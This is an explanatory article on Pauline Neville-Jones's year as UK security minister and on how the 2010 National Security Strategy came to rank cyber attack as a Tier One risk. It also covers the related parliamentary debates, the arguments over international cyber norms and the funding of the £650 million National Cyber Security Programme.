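# Pauline Neville-Jones as UK security minister and the rating of cyber attack as a Tier One risk

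## The security minister's post and how Britain ranked its risks in 2010

Pauline Neville-Jones, Baroness Neville-Jones, is a British Conservative politician and former diplomat. From May 2010 to May 2011 she was minister of state for security and counter-terrorism at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. In October 2010 the government published a ranking of national security risks, with cyber attack in the highest band alongside terrorism, international military crises, and major accidents or natural disasters. The next day it announced a four-year, £650 million National Cyber Security Programme.

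Neville-Jones served in the Diplomatic Service from 1963 to 1996, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *The Rt Hon. Baroness Neville-Jones of Hutton Roof DCMG*. In 1993 and 1994 she chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, the Cabinet Office body that assesses intelligence for ministers. She later chaired QinetiQ, a defence technology company then partly state-owned, until 2005. From 2005 to 2007 she chaired the Information Assurance Advisory Council. Information assurance means keeping information, and the systems that hold it, confidential, accurate and available, so she had dealt with computer security before she held political office. In 2007 David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, made her shadow security minister and his national security adviser. When he became Prime Minister in May 2010, he appointed her security minister.

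### A minister in one department, her subject in another

The post came with a seat on the National Security Council (NSC), the committee that Cameron set up on his government's first day to decide security policy. According to the UK Government's *National Security Council Established*, the Prime Minister chaired the council. The permanent members were the Deputy Prime Minister, the Chancellor, the foreign, home, defence and international development secretaries, and the security minister. Military and intelligence chiefs attended as required. Sir Peter Ricketts, until then the top official at the Foreign Office, became National Security Adviser and built up the council's structures from the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments. Neville-Jones was therefore one of eight ministers on the council, as was her superior, the Home Secretary Theresa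 May.

Most of the job was counter-terrorism. The Home Office's *Minister of State for Security and Counter Terrorism* lists duties from counter-terrorism law and policing to critical national infrastructure, security exports, and planning for mass fatalities and civil emergencies. It does not list cyber security, probably because it was written after Neville-Jones left. The list includes "terrorism prevention and investigation measures", and the government introduced the bill for those in Parliament on 23 May 2011, two weeks after her departure. The *Annual Report 2010–2011* (2011) of the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies, records that she was the minister responsible for cyber security throughout her time in office.

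Most of the officials who worked on cyber policy were elsewhere, in units that the previous Labour government had created. Labour announced two of them in its *Cyber Security Strategy of the United Kingdom* (2009). The Office of Cyber Security, in the Cabinet Office, was to be responsible for the strategy and lead a programme across departments that included work on skills, research, law and international engagement. The Cyber Security Operations Centre was to monitor networks, analyse attacks and coordinate responses. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, hosted the centre. GCHQ also protects government communications and holds most of the state's cyber expertise. Labour planned to have both units fully working by the end of March 2010, so they were barely running when the coalition took office in May.

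The new government kept them. A Cabinet Office (2010) staff chart for 30 June shows the Office of Cyber Security inside the National Security Secretariat, under Ricketts. That September the office expanded into the Office of Cyber Security and Information Assurance (OCSIA). The Intelligence and Security Committee reported that OCSIA had 27 staff and the operations centre had 19, and that 18 units across government had some responsibility for cyber security.

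The committee thought the arrangement "fundamentally flawed", because the minister was in the Home Office while work on cyber security was done in the Cabinet Office and GCHQ. When its members put this to Neville-Jones in January 2011, she conceded that there might be "a formal loophole in the system". She left the government on 9 May 2011, at her own request according to the UK Government's *Baroness Browning appointed as a Minister of State at the Home Office* (2011). Cameron made her his special representative to business on cyber security. Ministerial responsibility for the subject moved to the Cabinet Office eight days after she left.

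### How officials scored the risks

The government published the ranking on 18 October 2010 in its National Security Strategy (NSS), the Cabinet Office's *A Strong Britain in an Age of Uncertainty*. The NSS set aims and priorities, and the Strategic Defence and Security Review (SDSR), published on 19 October, turned them into decisions on forces, capabilities and money. In their foreword, Cameron and his deputy, Nick Clegg, called the NSS the country's first proper national security strategy. That description was partisan, since Labour had published one in 2008 and updated it in 2009, but the coalition did add an explicit order of priority.

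The ranking was based on a new exercise, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Officials adapted its method from the National Risk Register, a public list of civil emergencies such as floods and pandemics that draws on a confidential National Risk Assessment. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2010) ranked pandemic disease highest. The older exercise covered only domestic emergencies in the next five years. For the NSRA, officials extended the period to 20 years and included events overseas, according to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*.

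Subject-matter experts, analysts and intelligence specialists first identified risks that might arise within five years and within 20. A risk qualified if it was large enough to need government action, or if it had an ideological, international or political dimension. Officials left out the war in Afghanistan because British forces were already fighting it and the purpose was to plan for the future. For existing problems, such as organised crime, they considered how likely the level was to change markedly.

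For each risk, the assessors then took a plausible worst case. A specific event, such as a coastal flood across three regions, can be given a single likelihood and impact, which flooding in general cannot. (The risk register similarly uses a "reasonable worst case" for each emergency, according to an edition that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has republished.) The assessors scored each case for likelihood and for impact, which covered economic damage, casualties and "social/structural factors". They gave the most weight to immediate and direct harm to Britain's people, territory, economy, institutions and infrastructure, before any British response had reduced it.

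Next they plotted the cases on a matrix of likelihood and impact. Cases that scored high on both would generally be high priorities, and cases that scored low on both would be low ones. Cases that scored high on only one needed judgement. The Cabinet Office gave chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack as an example of a risk so damaging that it deserved priority even though it was unlikely. It also warned that some risks may look unlikely only because existing defences are reducing the likelihood, in which case the defences have to stay.

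The results went to the NSC, whose members also considered how well prepared the country was for each risk. They settled on 15 types of risk and sorted them into three tiers, with Tier One as the highest priority for the next five years. So ministers set the tiers, using officials' scores. The government published the method and the tiers, but not the scores or any rule for turning a position on the matrix into a tier. Officials were to repeat the assessment every two years.

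| Tier | Risks, in shortened form |
| --- | --- |
| One | International terrorism, or a significant rise in terrorism related to Northern Ireland; cyber attack by other states and large-scale cyber crime; a major accident or natural disaster, for example a flu pandemic or serious flooding on the coast; a military crisis between states that draws in the UK |
| Two | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by a state; major instability or civil war overseas that terrorists can exploit; a significant rise in organised crime; severe disruption to satellite information |
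| Three | A large conventional military attack on the UK; a significant rise in terrorists, criminals, illegal immigrants or illicit goods trying to cross the border; disruption to oil or gas supplies; a major radioactive release from a civil nuclear site; a conventional attack on a NATO or EU ally; an attack on an overseas territory; disruption to supplies of food, minerals or other resources |

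The full Tier One entry for cyber is "Hostile attacks upon UK cyber space by other states and large scale cyber crime." The category is broad. Suzannah Brecknell, writing in the magazine *Civil Service World* soon afterwards, noted that cyber attacks could mean anything from state-sponsored spying to opportunistic spam. The entry also covers large-scale cyber crime at its existing level, whereas the entry for organised crime, one tier lower, covers only a significant increase.

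A conventional attack that killed people in Britain and wrecked its infrastructure would be far worse than almost any theft of data, yet it ranked two tiers below cyber attack. This can happen when risks are ranked by both likelihood and impact. The government now publishes scores for each, and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic a likelihood of 4, meaning a 5–25% chance, and a catastrophic impact. In an invented example with both scored from 1 to 5, a serious cyber attack might get 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact, while an invasion gets 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Multiplying the scores, a simple method that the NSS does not prescribe, puts the cyber attack ahead by 15 to 5.

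Taking preparedness into account would probably widen the gap between cyber attack and invasion. Britain had its armed forces, its NATO allies and its nuclear weapons to protect it against invasion, while its central cyber office was about a year old. But the result depends heavily on invasion's likelihood score of 1. If a hostile power began to rearm and the assessors raised that score to 3, the two risks would tie at 15. The Cabinet Office justified a low likelihood by saying that no state then had both the capability and the intent to threaten British territory by conventional means. It added that either could change in a few years, and that diplomacy and deterrence were partly meant to stop lower-tier risks from rising.

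### The published reasons for the cyber rating

The NSS makes the case for putting cyber attack in Tier One in about a page. It first notes that hostile states and criminals were already attacking government, companies and citizens, and were stealing intellectual property, sensitive commercial and official information, and people's identities. Elsewhere in the document, the Cabinet Office explained that spies liked the method because they could work from a safe distance and because the difficulty of establishing who carried out an attack (attribution) lowered the political risk of getting caught.

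The second reason was that infrastructure, government and business relied more and more on the internet. The number of web users worldwide had grown from 16 million in 1995 to more than 1.7 billion, and the Cabinet Office expected there to be more connected devices than people by 2015. On this view, the threat would grow even if attackers became no more skilful, because they would have more to attack.

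Several examples supported the general argument. The Cabinet Office cited an estimate that cyber crime cost as much as $1 trillion a year worldwide, without naming its origin. London was due to host the Olympics in 2012, and Beijing had experienced 12 million cyber attacks a day during the 2008 games, though the figure means little without a definition of an attack, which the NSS does not give. Terrorists used the internet to organise and to reach people they might radicalise. Another example was Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in June 2010 that seemed to target industrial control equipment. It had done no damage in Britain. Brecknell reported that it had infected computers involved in Iran's nuclear programme but caused only a delay, and that most analysts thought a state-funded team must have written it.

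Of these reasons, the daily theft and fraud support a very high score for likelihood. The argument for a high impact score relied more on what a capable attacker might do to critical services, and the evidence for that was Stuxnet and a judgement that such disruption was feasible. The method called for a plausible worst case, but the NSS does not identify the one the assessors chose for cyber attack, so a reader cannot tell whether the two scores describe the same event.

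As its last reason, the Cabinet Office argued that Britain already had some strengths in cyber security and could use them for economic gain as well as for protection.

A place in Tier One did not automatically bring more money. The NSS makes this point three times, understandably, since the government was cutting public spending and had told the security departments to expect their share of the cuts. Some capabilities cost more than others whatever their priority, and some already had enough funding. An unlikely risk could still justify a large budget if its impact was very high, and the Cabinet Office gave nuclear deterrence as an example. The top tier showed where the government had to make a particular effort. Counter-terrorism was already a large operation, so the plan was to protect existing intelligence and policing capabilities while still finding some savings. For cyber security,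 ministers promised a "transformative programme" and committed new money to it in the SDSR the next day.

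## Neville-Jones's case that cyber attack is a matter of national security

Neville-Jones explained why she treated cyber attack as a national security problem in a speech to the House of Lords on 14 October 2010, four days before the government published the National Security Strategy. She was replying for the government at the end of a two-hour debate on a report by the Lords' European Union Committee about large-scale cyber attacks. Lord Hannay, the new chairman of the sub-committee that wrote the report, thought this was the House's first serious, full-scale debate on the threat. Parallel Parliament's *Cyberattacks* (2010) reprints her speech from the official record.

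In the full debate on Parallel Parliament (2010), Lord Rosser, speaking for the Labour opposition, asked how high a priority cyber security had against other spending. Because of the timing, Neville-Jones could not yet disclose the ranking or the money, and said only that the House would find that the government had given the subject "due prominence and priority". She also left out the statistics, because Iain Lobban, the director of GCHQ, had given them in a speech that week. Lobban had reported more than 20,000 malicious emails a month on government networks, 1,000 of them deliberately aimed at those networks. Neville-Jones instead argued why the subject belonged to national security and what the government should do first.

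### Security at home and abroad

Neville-Jones saw no real distinction between threats abroad and threats at home. She argued that the government has to act overseas to reduce dangers in Britain, and that it cannot deal with threats overseas if it neglects them at home. Both kinds of work need working communications. Frigates and submarines may protect an aircraft carrier, she said, but if the whole group loses its communications it is "dead in the water". In domestic counter-terrorism, terrorists organise over computer networks and the state uses networks to stop them, so she argued that Britain had to be able to disrupt their communications while keeping its own safe.

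This argument holds even if no cyber attack ever kills anyone directly. If an attacker can disable a carrier by cutting its communications, then protecting those communications is part of the carrier's cost. But the argument shows only that Britain depended on its networks. Neville-Jones offered no evidence on whether a hostile state could cut off a naval group's communications.

Two former Labour defence secretaries explained why an enemy might choose cyber attack. Lord Browne warned that NATO's conventional strength could mislead its members into expecting enemies to fight on NATO's terms, when a sensible enemy would choose another method. Lord Reid compared cyber attack with a nuclear explosion high above Britain, which would knock out the country's electronics. The missile would take years to develop and everyone would know who had fired it, whereas a cyber attack would be cheap and easy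 to disguise.

Neville-Jones then said that states were stealing intellectual property, which they could exploit for themselves and perhaps turn against Britain, and that criminals and terrorists were using the same networks. Lord Jopling, who had chaired the committee's inquiry, had opened the debate by separating cyber attack from cyber crime. He defined a cyber attack as one that aims to destroy or disable a major network, such as a power or banking system, whereas cyber criminals need the network to keep running. By that definition, most of what Neville-Jones described was not cyber attack. Her carrier example was about disruption, while most of her account of current attackers was about theft. She did not say how far the evidence for one supported the other, and the Tier One entry later covered both.

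She thought the economy connected them. Answering questions in the Lords about stolen technology on 2 November 2010, she said that an economy like Britain's depended on its capacity to innovate and on the intellectual capital behind it, so the government's strategy was about prosperity as well as security (Parallel Parliament, 2010). Lord West, her Labour predecessor as security minister, said that thieves had taken the complete designs of engines and aircraft from British and American companies. She agreed that such thefts had happened, though the government was still trying to put a value on them. She had conceded in October that national security was "rather a big term". The theft of a military aircraft's design can reasonably be called a security matter, but the case is weaker for ordinary commercial secrets, since the same reasoning would cover almost any large economic loss.

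Neville-Jones discussed terrorism most fully in *Tackling online jihad*, a speech at Wilton Park, the Foreign Office's conference centre, published in February 2011 (Neville-Jones, 2011). She listed four ways terrorists used the internet: to spread propaganda, research targets and techniques, recruit and radicalise people, and carry out cyber attacks. Nearly all her examples concerned the first three. Al-Qaeda's English-language magazine *Inspire* taught readers to make bombs and advised them to stay away from established groups to be harder to detect. Roshonara Choudhry, a 21-year-old student, had tried to kill the MP Stephen Timms, apparently after watching hours of extremist videos and without links to any group. Officials had generally assumed that radicalisation needed personal contact, and the case made them reconsider.

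She gave no example of a cyber attack by terrorists. She thought the risk of terrorists developing a serious ability to hack into critical infrastructure was likely to grow, and that an attempt of some kind was so likely that the government had to plan for it. The likelihood of an attempt does not show how much damage it would do. Online propaganda is also a different problem from network security, because propagandists need the network to work, and taking down their videos does not protect infrastructure such as power stations.

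### Defences before attribution

Neville-Jones told the Lords that attribution was difficult, which made it hard to know how to respond. She wanted work on it to continue, because without it there would never be enough successful prosecutions to put attackers off. But she argued that, at the same time or preferably earlier, Britain should improve its defences, strengthen deterrence and build the ability to disrupt attackers, since these were within its own control.

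She illustrated the point with something she had heard on a visit to the National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart. Few security officers in large companies, even internet providers, knew what their own systems looked like when they were running normally. Without that knowledge, they were unlikely to notice an intruder, and noticing unusual behaviour is the first line of defence. A company can learn how its systems normally run without knowing anything about who might attack it.

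She also cited Lobban's estimate that good practice could deal with 80 per cent of vulnerabilities. She did not mention his further point, reported in RUSI's *Tackling the Cyber Threat*, that the other 20 per cent was more complex and that higher walls would not solve it. That 20 per cent probably includes threats from the most capable states, which are the main reason for treating cyber attack as more than a matter of crime and office discipline. Her order of work was a sensible way to stop most attacks cheaply, but it would do less against the worst ones.

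Deterrence is the hardest item on her list to achieve before attribution, because a government cannot threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify. It can still discourage attacks by making them likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. She may have meant this, though she did not say so. Hannay had raised the problem earlier in the debate, using the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye's comparison with the first years of nuclear weapons, when nobody knew whether deterrence would work. He thought massive retaliation for a cyber attack might do more harm than the attack by bringing down large parts of the internet. She did not discuss retaliation in her reply.

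She also did not fully answer Lord Harris of Haringey, a Labour peer who had worked on police efforts against online crime. He asked who was in charge of setting security standards for infrastructure, attributing attacks, recovering from them and carrying out any retaliation. She said that most of the government's cyber capabilities were in the Cabinet Office. When Lord Clark of Windermere asked on 2 November which department led, she replied that it was the Cabinet Office and that she was the minister responsible there, although her post was in the Home Office. The Intelligence and Security Committee soon criticised this arrangement.

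In the same exchange West asked whether she agreed with the head of MI5, who had named China, and she declined to answer. A year later, when she was no longer a minister, a BBC radio interviewer asked her whether China and Russia were among the countries involved in cyber attacks. She replied "They certainly are", according to Eurasia Review's *UK Accuses China And Russia Of Cyber Attacks*. She added that many of the attackers were individuals who then tried to sell what they had stolen, according to The Independent's *China and Russia accused of orchestrating cyber attacks*. If she was right, attribution is harder still, because investigators who trace an attack to a person must also show whether a government was behind it.

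### The argument over international rules

Several speakers in October 2010 wanted international rules. Browne said there was too little treaty law on cyber operations and that governments urgently needed to define how international law applied to cyber attack and defence. Lord Mackenzie, a former police officer, thought properly policed rules would deter countries from ignoring attacks launched from their territory. Hannay called for talks between the United States, China, Russia, and the EU and its leading members, but thought it too soon to say whether they should lead to a treaty or something looser.

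Neville-Jones accepted that a convention with real "rules of the road" would be extremely attractive. Her first objection was that other signatories might cheat while Britain kept to the rules, so signing could make Britain less safe. Her second was that nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors could check the arms control agreements she had grown up with by counting missiles, but a program written to attack a power grid can be copied in seconds and kept on an ordinary computer. The second objection strengthens the first, because cheating matters most when other states cannot detect it. She did not rule out a convention for ever, but she doubted that one would serve British interests in "so immature an area".

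Her objections to treaties that restrain what states do have much less force against treaties on crime. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Britain ratified in 2011, is meant to speed up cross-border investigations, according to Counter Terror Business' *Keeping an eye on cyberspace*. A government can see whether another member answers its requests for help, and it gives up no weapon by joining. Neville-Jones had argued for such cooperation when she told the Lords that Britain could not bring foreign attackers to justice without help from other countries.

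William Hague, the Foreign Secretary, argued for agreed rules at the Munich Security Conference on 4 February 2011. In *Security and freedom in the cyber age*, he said that the threats were global and so needed a collective response, but that about thirty international organisations were discussing them in a fragmented way. He described an email that a hostile state's intelligence agency had recently sent to three of his staff. It appeared to come from a British colleague and had malicious code attached, but security systems stopped it before it reached them. He proposed seven principles, including that governments should act proportionately and lawfully online, that information should flow freely, and that states should work together against criminals. He also offered to host a conference.

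Hague also called for "rules of the road", but he meant norms, which are standards that governments accept publicly and that carry political and diplomatic weight. Neville-Jones had used the phrase for a binding convention, as opposed to a code of conduct. Hague's principles included no inspections or penalties. A state that accepts a norm does not disarm, so it loses less if others cheat, and it gains a standard by which to criticise them. The two ministers therefore disagreed less than their speeches suggest, though Hague was much more hopeful about what talks could achieve.

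In November 2011, the government's position on treaties matched the one Neville-Jones had taken a year earlier. More than 700 people from 60 countries, including Russia and China, attended the London Conference on Cyberspace on 1 and 2 November. In *Foreign Secretary's closing remarks at the London Conference on Cyberspace*, Hague reported that delegates agreed that existing international law applied to what governments did online, and that there was no appetite for new binding agreements on international security. A British embassy spokeswoman said afterwards that Britain and the United States generally thought such agreements a bad idea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cyber Norms Mulled at London Meeting*.

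Others reached the same conclusion for different reasons. An American official argued that the technology changed so fast that a treaty would be out of date before negotiators finished it. Sommer (2011), in *Who should fight cyberspace's battles?*, noted that terms such as "cyberweapon" are hard to define.

The conference provides weaker support for Hague's alternative. China and Russia had proposed their own code of conduct at the United Nations that September, and James Lewis, an American cyber security specialist, told the Arms Control Association that Western governments had not pushed hard in London because they feared talks with the two countries would break down. The law professor David Fidler said the gap between the interest in the conference and its results suggested that global governance of cyberspace was "in trouble", according to *London Conference reveals 'fault lines' in global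 cyberspace and cybersecurity governance* (2011). Only the third conference in the series, in Seoul in 2013, produced a written framework, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Discusses Cyber Norms*.

Norms also depend on attribution, as Hague acknowledged. He expected "vigorous private discussions" with the governments responsible, particularly if Britain got better at tracing attacks, according to *Britain warns over state-sponsored cyber attacks* (2011). Britain did get better at this, and in October 2018 it publicly blamed a series of attacks on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and published evidence that companies could use to check their own systems, according to a Lords speech on Parallel Parliament. Attribution helps a government to criticise a state that has broken a norm, but it does not answer Neville-Jones's point about verification, because tracing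 an attack afterwards is much easier than finding out what a state is holding in reserve.

### Who has to act

She thought the government should lead, starting with its own systems. Officials had already combined the strategies for cyber security and information assurance, which she considered too closely related to keep apart. Good information assurance meant keeping software up to date, but it also depended on how people behaved. The government could hardly urge others to adopt good practice if it did not do so itself.

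Most of the work, however, would have to involve private companies. Neville-Jones wanted Britain to have communications secure enough that businesses would choose to invest there, and said the government could not build them alone. By partnership she meant making policy with companies, both on general direction and on day-to-day protection, rather than getting them to pay or to follow instructions. Government experts would help companies defend themselves. Harris had heard that attackers, possibly backed by states, had deeply penetrated some major government contractors, and he asked for an assurance that the contractors were adequately protected. She replied only in general terms that Britain was not doing badly but had more to do. However good the partnership is, some companies will spend too little on security, because they pay for it themselves while their customers and the country bear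 much of the harm from a failure. She did not propose any legal duties in 2010.

Neville-Jones was blunter about crime. When Harris asked whether Britain was doing enough, she said no, and that the country was "barely at the starting gate". Harris was worried by rumours that a planned national crime agency would too soon absorb a small police unit that had recently arrested six people over the theft of more than 10,000 bank account details. She said that ministers had not decided, but that online crime would be a priority.

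Neville-Jones repeatedly raised the need for skills. "We do not have enough people," she said, and she looked to universities to train more specialists. She also wanted ordinary computer users to learn better habits, which she regarded as part of national security. At Wilton Park she also looked to the public to report terrorist websites. The police had set up a unit to take these reports, and she said that internet providers responded more readily to complaints from customers than from governments.

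Baroness Hamwee, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether planners of emergency exercises should involve broadcasters, since mobile networks had struggled after the London bombings of July 2005 because so many people phoned their families. Neville-Jones agreed that the media were vital in an emergency. She added that hardly any exercise could now leave out electronic systems, so exercises for other emergencies should test cyber defences too.

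Abroad, her main concern was that poorly defended allies would expose Britain. ENISA, the EU's network security agency, could help by raising standards in weaker member states and by linking police bodies such as Europol. Hannay had called the government's attitude to the agency "rather grudging", and Mackenzie had called it lukewarm. Neville-Jones said that the government supported ENISA but wanted reasons before agreeing to a large increase in its budget. She did not want the EU to take on anything labelled national security. She was warmer about NATO and said she would very much like to see it active, although West had doubted that it had much of a role unless someone threatened a member's security. She also wanted NATO and the EU to work together on cyber security, but admitted that other disputes between them stood in the way.

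### Her views after office

Neville-Jones has kept to most of these views since leaving office. In a lecture in Leeds in March 2014, she said that protecting the economy and protecting national security "march hand in hand", that attackers had the advantage, and that industry would have to find many of the solutions, according to GSAL (2014), the school that hosted it. But her view on whether partnership is enough has changed. After the ransomware attack on Marks & Spencer in 2025, she and Harris called for a law requiring large companies to assess and report on their digital resilience, in The House's *The cyber security bill must go further*. She has also tried to limit what the law demands. In 2026 she proposed amending the government's cyber security bill to define an "incident" as an event likely to cause harm, rather than one merely capable of it, according to the amendment papers for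 the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. That July she told a Lords committee that cyber security had started as a partnership and that the latest measures were weakening it, according to the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). She wanted the government to share more information with companies, and companies to take responsibility for their suppliers' security.

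## The £650 million programme and how much of it was her doing

Neville-Jones could not tell the Lords on 14 October 2010 what the government planned to spend on cyber security. Five days later, in the Strategic Defence and Security Review, *Securing Britain in an Age of Uncertainty* (2010), the government promised £650 million of new investment over four years. That is about £160 million a year, less than the £229 million that the government's fund for preventing conflict overseas received in 2010/11. But the money came at a time of deep cuts and was on top of GCHQ's existing funding. Robert Hannigan worked on cyber security in the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office before he became head of GCHQ in 2014. In *Organising a Government for Cyber* (2019), he thought the investment sent "a powerful signal" about the importance of the subject.

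### Where the money went

In the SDSR, ministers set out work for several departments but did not say how they would divide the money.

| Area | What ministers promised | Main body involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | One place for the public and businesses to report cyber crime; training for investigators; a cyber crime strategy by late autumn 2010 | Home Office |
| Detection and defence | Better cyber products and services; more investment in intelligence | GCHQ and its operations centre |
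| Armed forces | A Defence Cyber Operations Group to protect military networks and make cyber part of operations and training | Ministry of Defence |
| Infrastructure | Secure online public services; support for key industries and privately owned networks, such as those in energy | Department for Business |
| Research | Long-term support for work on cyber security | Research councils |
| Skills and habits | Education for future specialists; campaigns for safer behaviour online | Get Safe Online, an awareness campaign |
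| Alliances | An agreement with the United States to share information and run joint operations; help for partner countries | Not specified |
| Management | An office to set priorities and coordinate the funding | OCSIA |

The defence plans went beyond protection. The ministry was also to test whether cyber capabilities could achieve national security aims more cheaply and effectively, which probably meant disrupting opponents' systems.

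Most of the money went to GCHQ. Hannigan put its share at nearly 60 per cent, or roughly £390 million if that applies to the full sum. He recalled that some 15 departments, agencies and law enforcement bodies thought they had a key role in cyber security, but only two parts of government recruited and kept specialists. MI5's centre for protecting infrastructure had a small group, and GCHQ's information assurance arm had most of the rest. Hannigan later ran GCHQ, so he is not a neutral witness, but ministers had little alternative to funding GCHQ unless they were willing to wait for other departments to hire and train specialists.

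Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister who took over cyber security after Neville-Jones left, said in *Making travel safer in cyberspace* (2011) that money would also go to the Ministry of Defence, the police, courses in schools and colleges, and a public awareness campaign. He said it would also support learning from private companies, which were often far ahead of the government.

OCSIA oversaw the programme from the Cabinet Office, under a Cabinet committee that Hague chaired. GCHQ received most of the money, and its director reports to the Foreign Secretary. So neither OCSIA nor GCHQ belonged to Neville-Jones's department.

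Some reports give the sum as £500 million. Hague spoke of "£500million extra" the day before the government published the SDSR, according to Channel 4 News' *Security strategy warns of terror and cyber-attacks* (2010). RUSI repeated the figure that month, and The Register's *UK security minister steps down* used it the following May. Neither Hague's remark nor the SDSR explains the difference. The £500 million was probably an early or rounded figure that journalists went on using. The other £150 million could instead have been money already in departments' budgets, but ministers described the whole £650 million as new. The £650 million figure is safer because it is in the document that the government presented to Parliament.

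### The plans made in opposition

The case for Neville-Jones as a principal author of the programme begins in 2006, when she chaired the Conservatives' policy group on national and international security. The group's interim report that year proposed a security minister of Cabinet rank and a national security council chaired by the Prime Minister, according to Bruce Anderson's newspaper column *Bold Tory thinking on the security of our nation*.

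The group repeated the proposal for a council in its final report, the Conservative Party's *An Unquiet World* (2007), after hearing from more than 120 witnesses. It complained that foreign, defence and domestic security policy had separate budgets, and that departments had to piece together money for shared aims from funds meant for something else. It wanted ministers to agree on the aim before finding the money. A council in the Cabinet Office, with a small staff of its own, would regularly review the main threats. The group borrowed the idea from the United States but rejected the American practice of having a separate homeland security council, because it wanted one body to deal with threats at home and abroad. In October 2010, the government followed much the same order, publishing its priorities one day and its spending decisions the next.

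The report contains much less on cyber security. Its passages on resilience cover terrorism, fuel protests, natural disasters and poor communications between the emergency services, but not cyber attack. Neville-Jones knew the subject, because she chaired the Information Assurance Advisory Council for much of this period. Either she did not yet consider cyber attack one of the main threats, or she did not persuade her colleagues that it was.

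By January 2010 the Conservative Party had a cyber policy, set out in *A Resilient Nation*, a green paper of proposals for discussion. It said the threat was "widely disregarded" and compared the position with counter-terrorism before Britain created a joint centre to analyse terrorist threats. GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, MI5, the Metropolitan Police and others all worked on cyber security but had no shared picture of what was happening. The party proposed to build a Cyber Threat and Assessment Centre from Labour's new operations centre, to give users that picture and take reports of all incidents. The centre would later develop the ability to respond to attacks. The party also wanted police officers at all levels to understand computers, and it proposed a national competition to interest young people in cyber security careers.

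Cameron launched the green paper on 15 January. His party complained that Labour's centre would only analyse threats and not act on them. The government dismissed the claim that Britain was unprepared, according to The Register's *UK.gov dismisses Tory claims UK cyberspace is defenceless* (2010).

The green paper has no author's name on its cover, but Neville-Jones was the shadow security minister and its notes cite two of her speeches, so she very probably had a large part in it. Several of its ideas later appeared in government policy. The party had proposed a "Cyber Security and Information Assurance Unit", and that September the Cabinet Office combined the two subjects in OCSIA. The party had also wanted a council to bring together the private owners of infrastructure, and ministers promised a similar one in the SDSR. They put money into the existing assessment centre at GCHQ instead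 of creating the new one the party had proposed.

The green paper also sets out the method behind the ranking. The NSC would assess risks over the long term, rank the main ones in a national security strategy, and then oversee a defence and security review to implement it. But the party did not say where cyber attack should rank or how much to spend on it. It gave energy security a full-page annex and promised to make it an "urgent" priority. Nine months later, ministers put disruption to oil and gas supplies in the third tier and cyber attack in the first. The party's plans therefore explain why ministers ranked the risks much better than why they chose that order.

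### The credit she received

When Neville-Jones left office, Cameron wrote to her, "You drew up the original plans for the National Security Council," and said the same of the National Security Strategy, according to IFSEC Insider's *Baroness Pauline-Neville Jones stands down as security and counter-terrorism minister* (2011). His claim is specific and her group's reports support it, although prime ministers are generous in such letters. The Civil Service Quarterly's *10 years of the National Security Council* (2020) gives a slightly different account, in which Cameron and a group of advisers, including Neville-Jones, first raised the idea of the council. Some officials were cynical, and one called instant coordination across departments in a crisis "a dream".

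In the passages IFSEC Insider published, Cameron did not mention the cyber rating or the money. Neville-Jones wrote that cyber security was "now established as a frontline priority", without saying who had established it. She was pleased to see "the concept of national security as we conceived it" in the strategy, and said she had participated in the NSC's work.

Maude credited her more directly on cyber security, telling a conference on 1 June 2011 that she had a real passion for the subject and had done a great deal in the past year to push it up the national agenda. He was paying a courtesy to his predecessor, but she had also been the minister responsible in the year officials prepared the programme. Still, she could have raised the subject's profile without deciding its risk rating or its budget.

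The Register made the strongest claim, reporting that Neville-Jones was credited with making cyber security a top-tier priority and that she had "secured" the extra £500 million. It did not say who credited her or how she got the money. She had the opportunity, since she sat on the NSC and cyber security was part of her job. She very likely argued for both the priority and the money, but that is an inference from her position and her known views.

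### Other people who made the case

The NSC made the decisions collectively. It had grown from eight ministers in May to 11 by October, according to the SDSR. The Chancellor was already a member, and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, was among those added. Neville-Jones could not have obtained £650 million without at least their consent. The Cabinet Office, rather than the Home Office, developed and coordinated the strategy.

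The coalition inherited more from Labour than the cyber units of 2009. Gordon Brown had commissioned the first attempt to define the problem in 2007, according to Hannigan, and Brown's officials concluded that the government needed central control and more people with the right skills. The Conservatives complained of much the same weaknesses in 2010. Labour's updated security strategy had also listed cyber security as one of its "threat domains", alongside nuclear weapons, maritime security and space. The coalition's main changes were to include cyber security in an explicit ranking of risks and to give it a much larger budget.

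Senior officials were also making the case in public. GCHQ's director, Iain Lobban, called the threat "real and credible" in the speech that Neville-Jones cited in the Lords, and said it went to the heart of Britain's economic well-being, according to RUSI. Neil Thompson, the director of the Office of Cyber Security, told a RUSI audience on 13 October that "the risk trajectories are going the wrong way". Neville-Jones spoke in the Lords the next day. The timing of these speeches suggests that the government was preparing the public for a decision it had largely made, but it does not show who had persuaded whom.

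Lobban was well placed to persuade ministers, because he could attend the NSC and GCHQ knew more about attacks on government networks than anyone else there. GCHQ also stood to gain most from a high rating, though that does not make its advice wrong. GCHQ may therefore have influenced the outcome at least as much as a junior minister did.

Hague had more political influence than Neville-Jones. Hannigan wrote that Cameron chose him to chair the Cabinet committee on cyber because he was senior among his colleagues and close to Cameron and the Chancellor, George Osborne. Hague was also passionate about the subject. In an early letter to Cameron and the Cabinet, he set the aim of making Britain "the safest place to live and do business online". The reasoning was that making Britain a harder target would send criminals elsewhere and make the country more attractive to investors.

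Hannigan's account deserves some caution on this point, because Hague wrote its foreword and chaired RUSI, which published it. The SDSR's chart of the NSC's sub-committees in October 2010 shows none for cyber security, so Hague probably began chairing one later. If so, his committee is good evidence of who steered the programme but weak evidence of who got cyber attack rated a Tier One risk.

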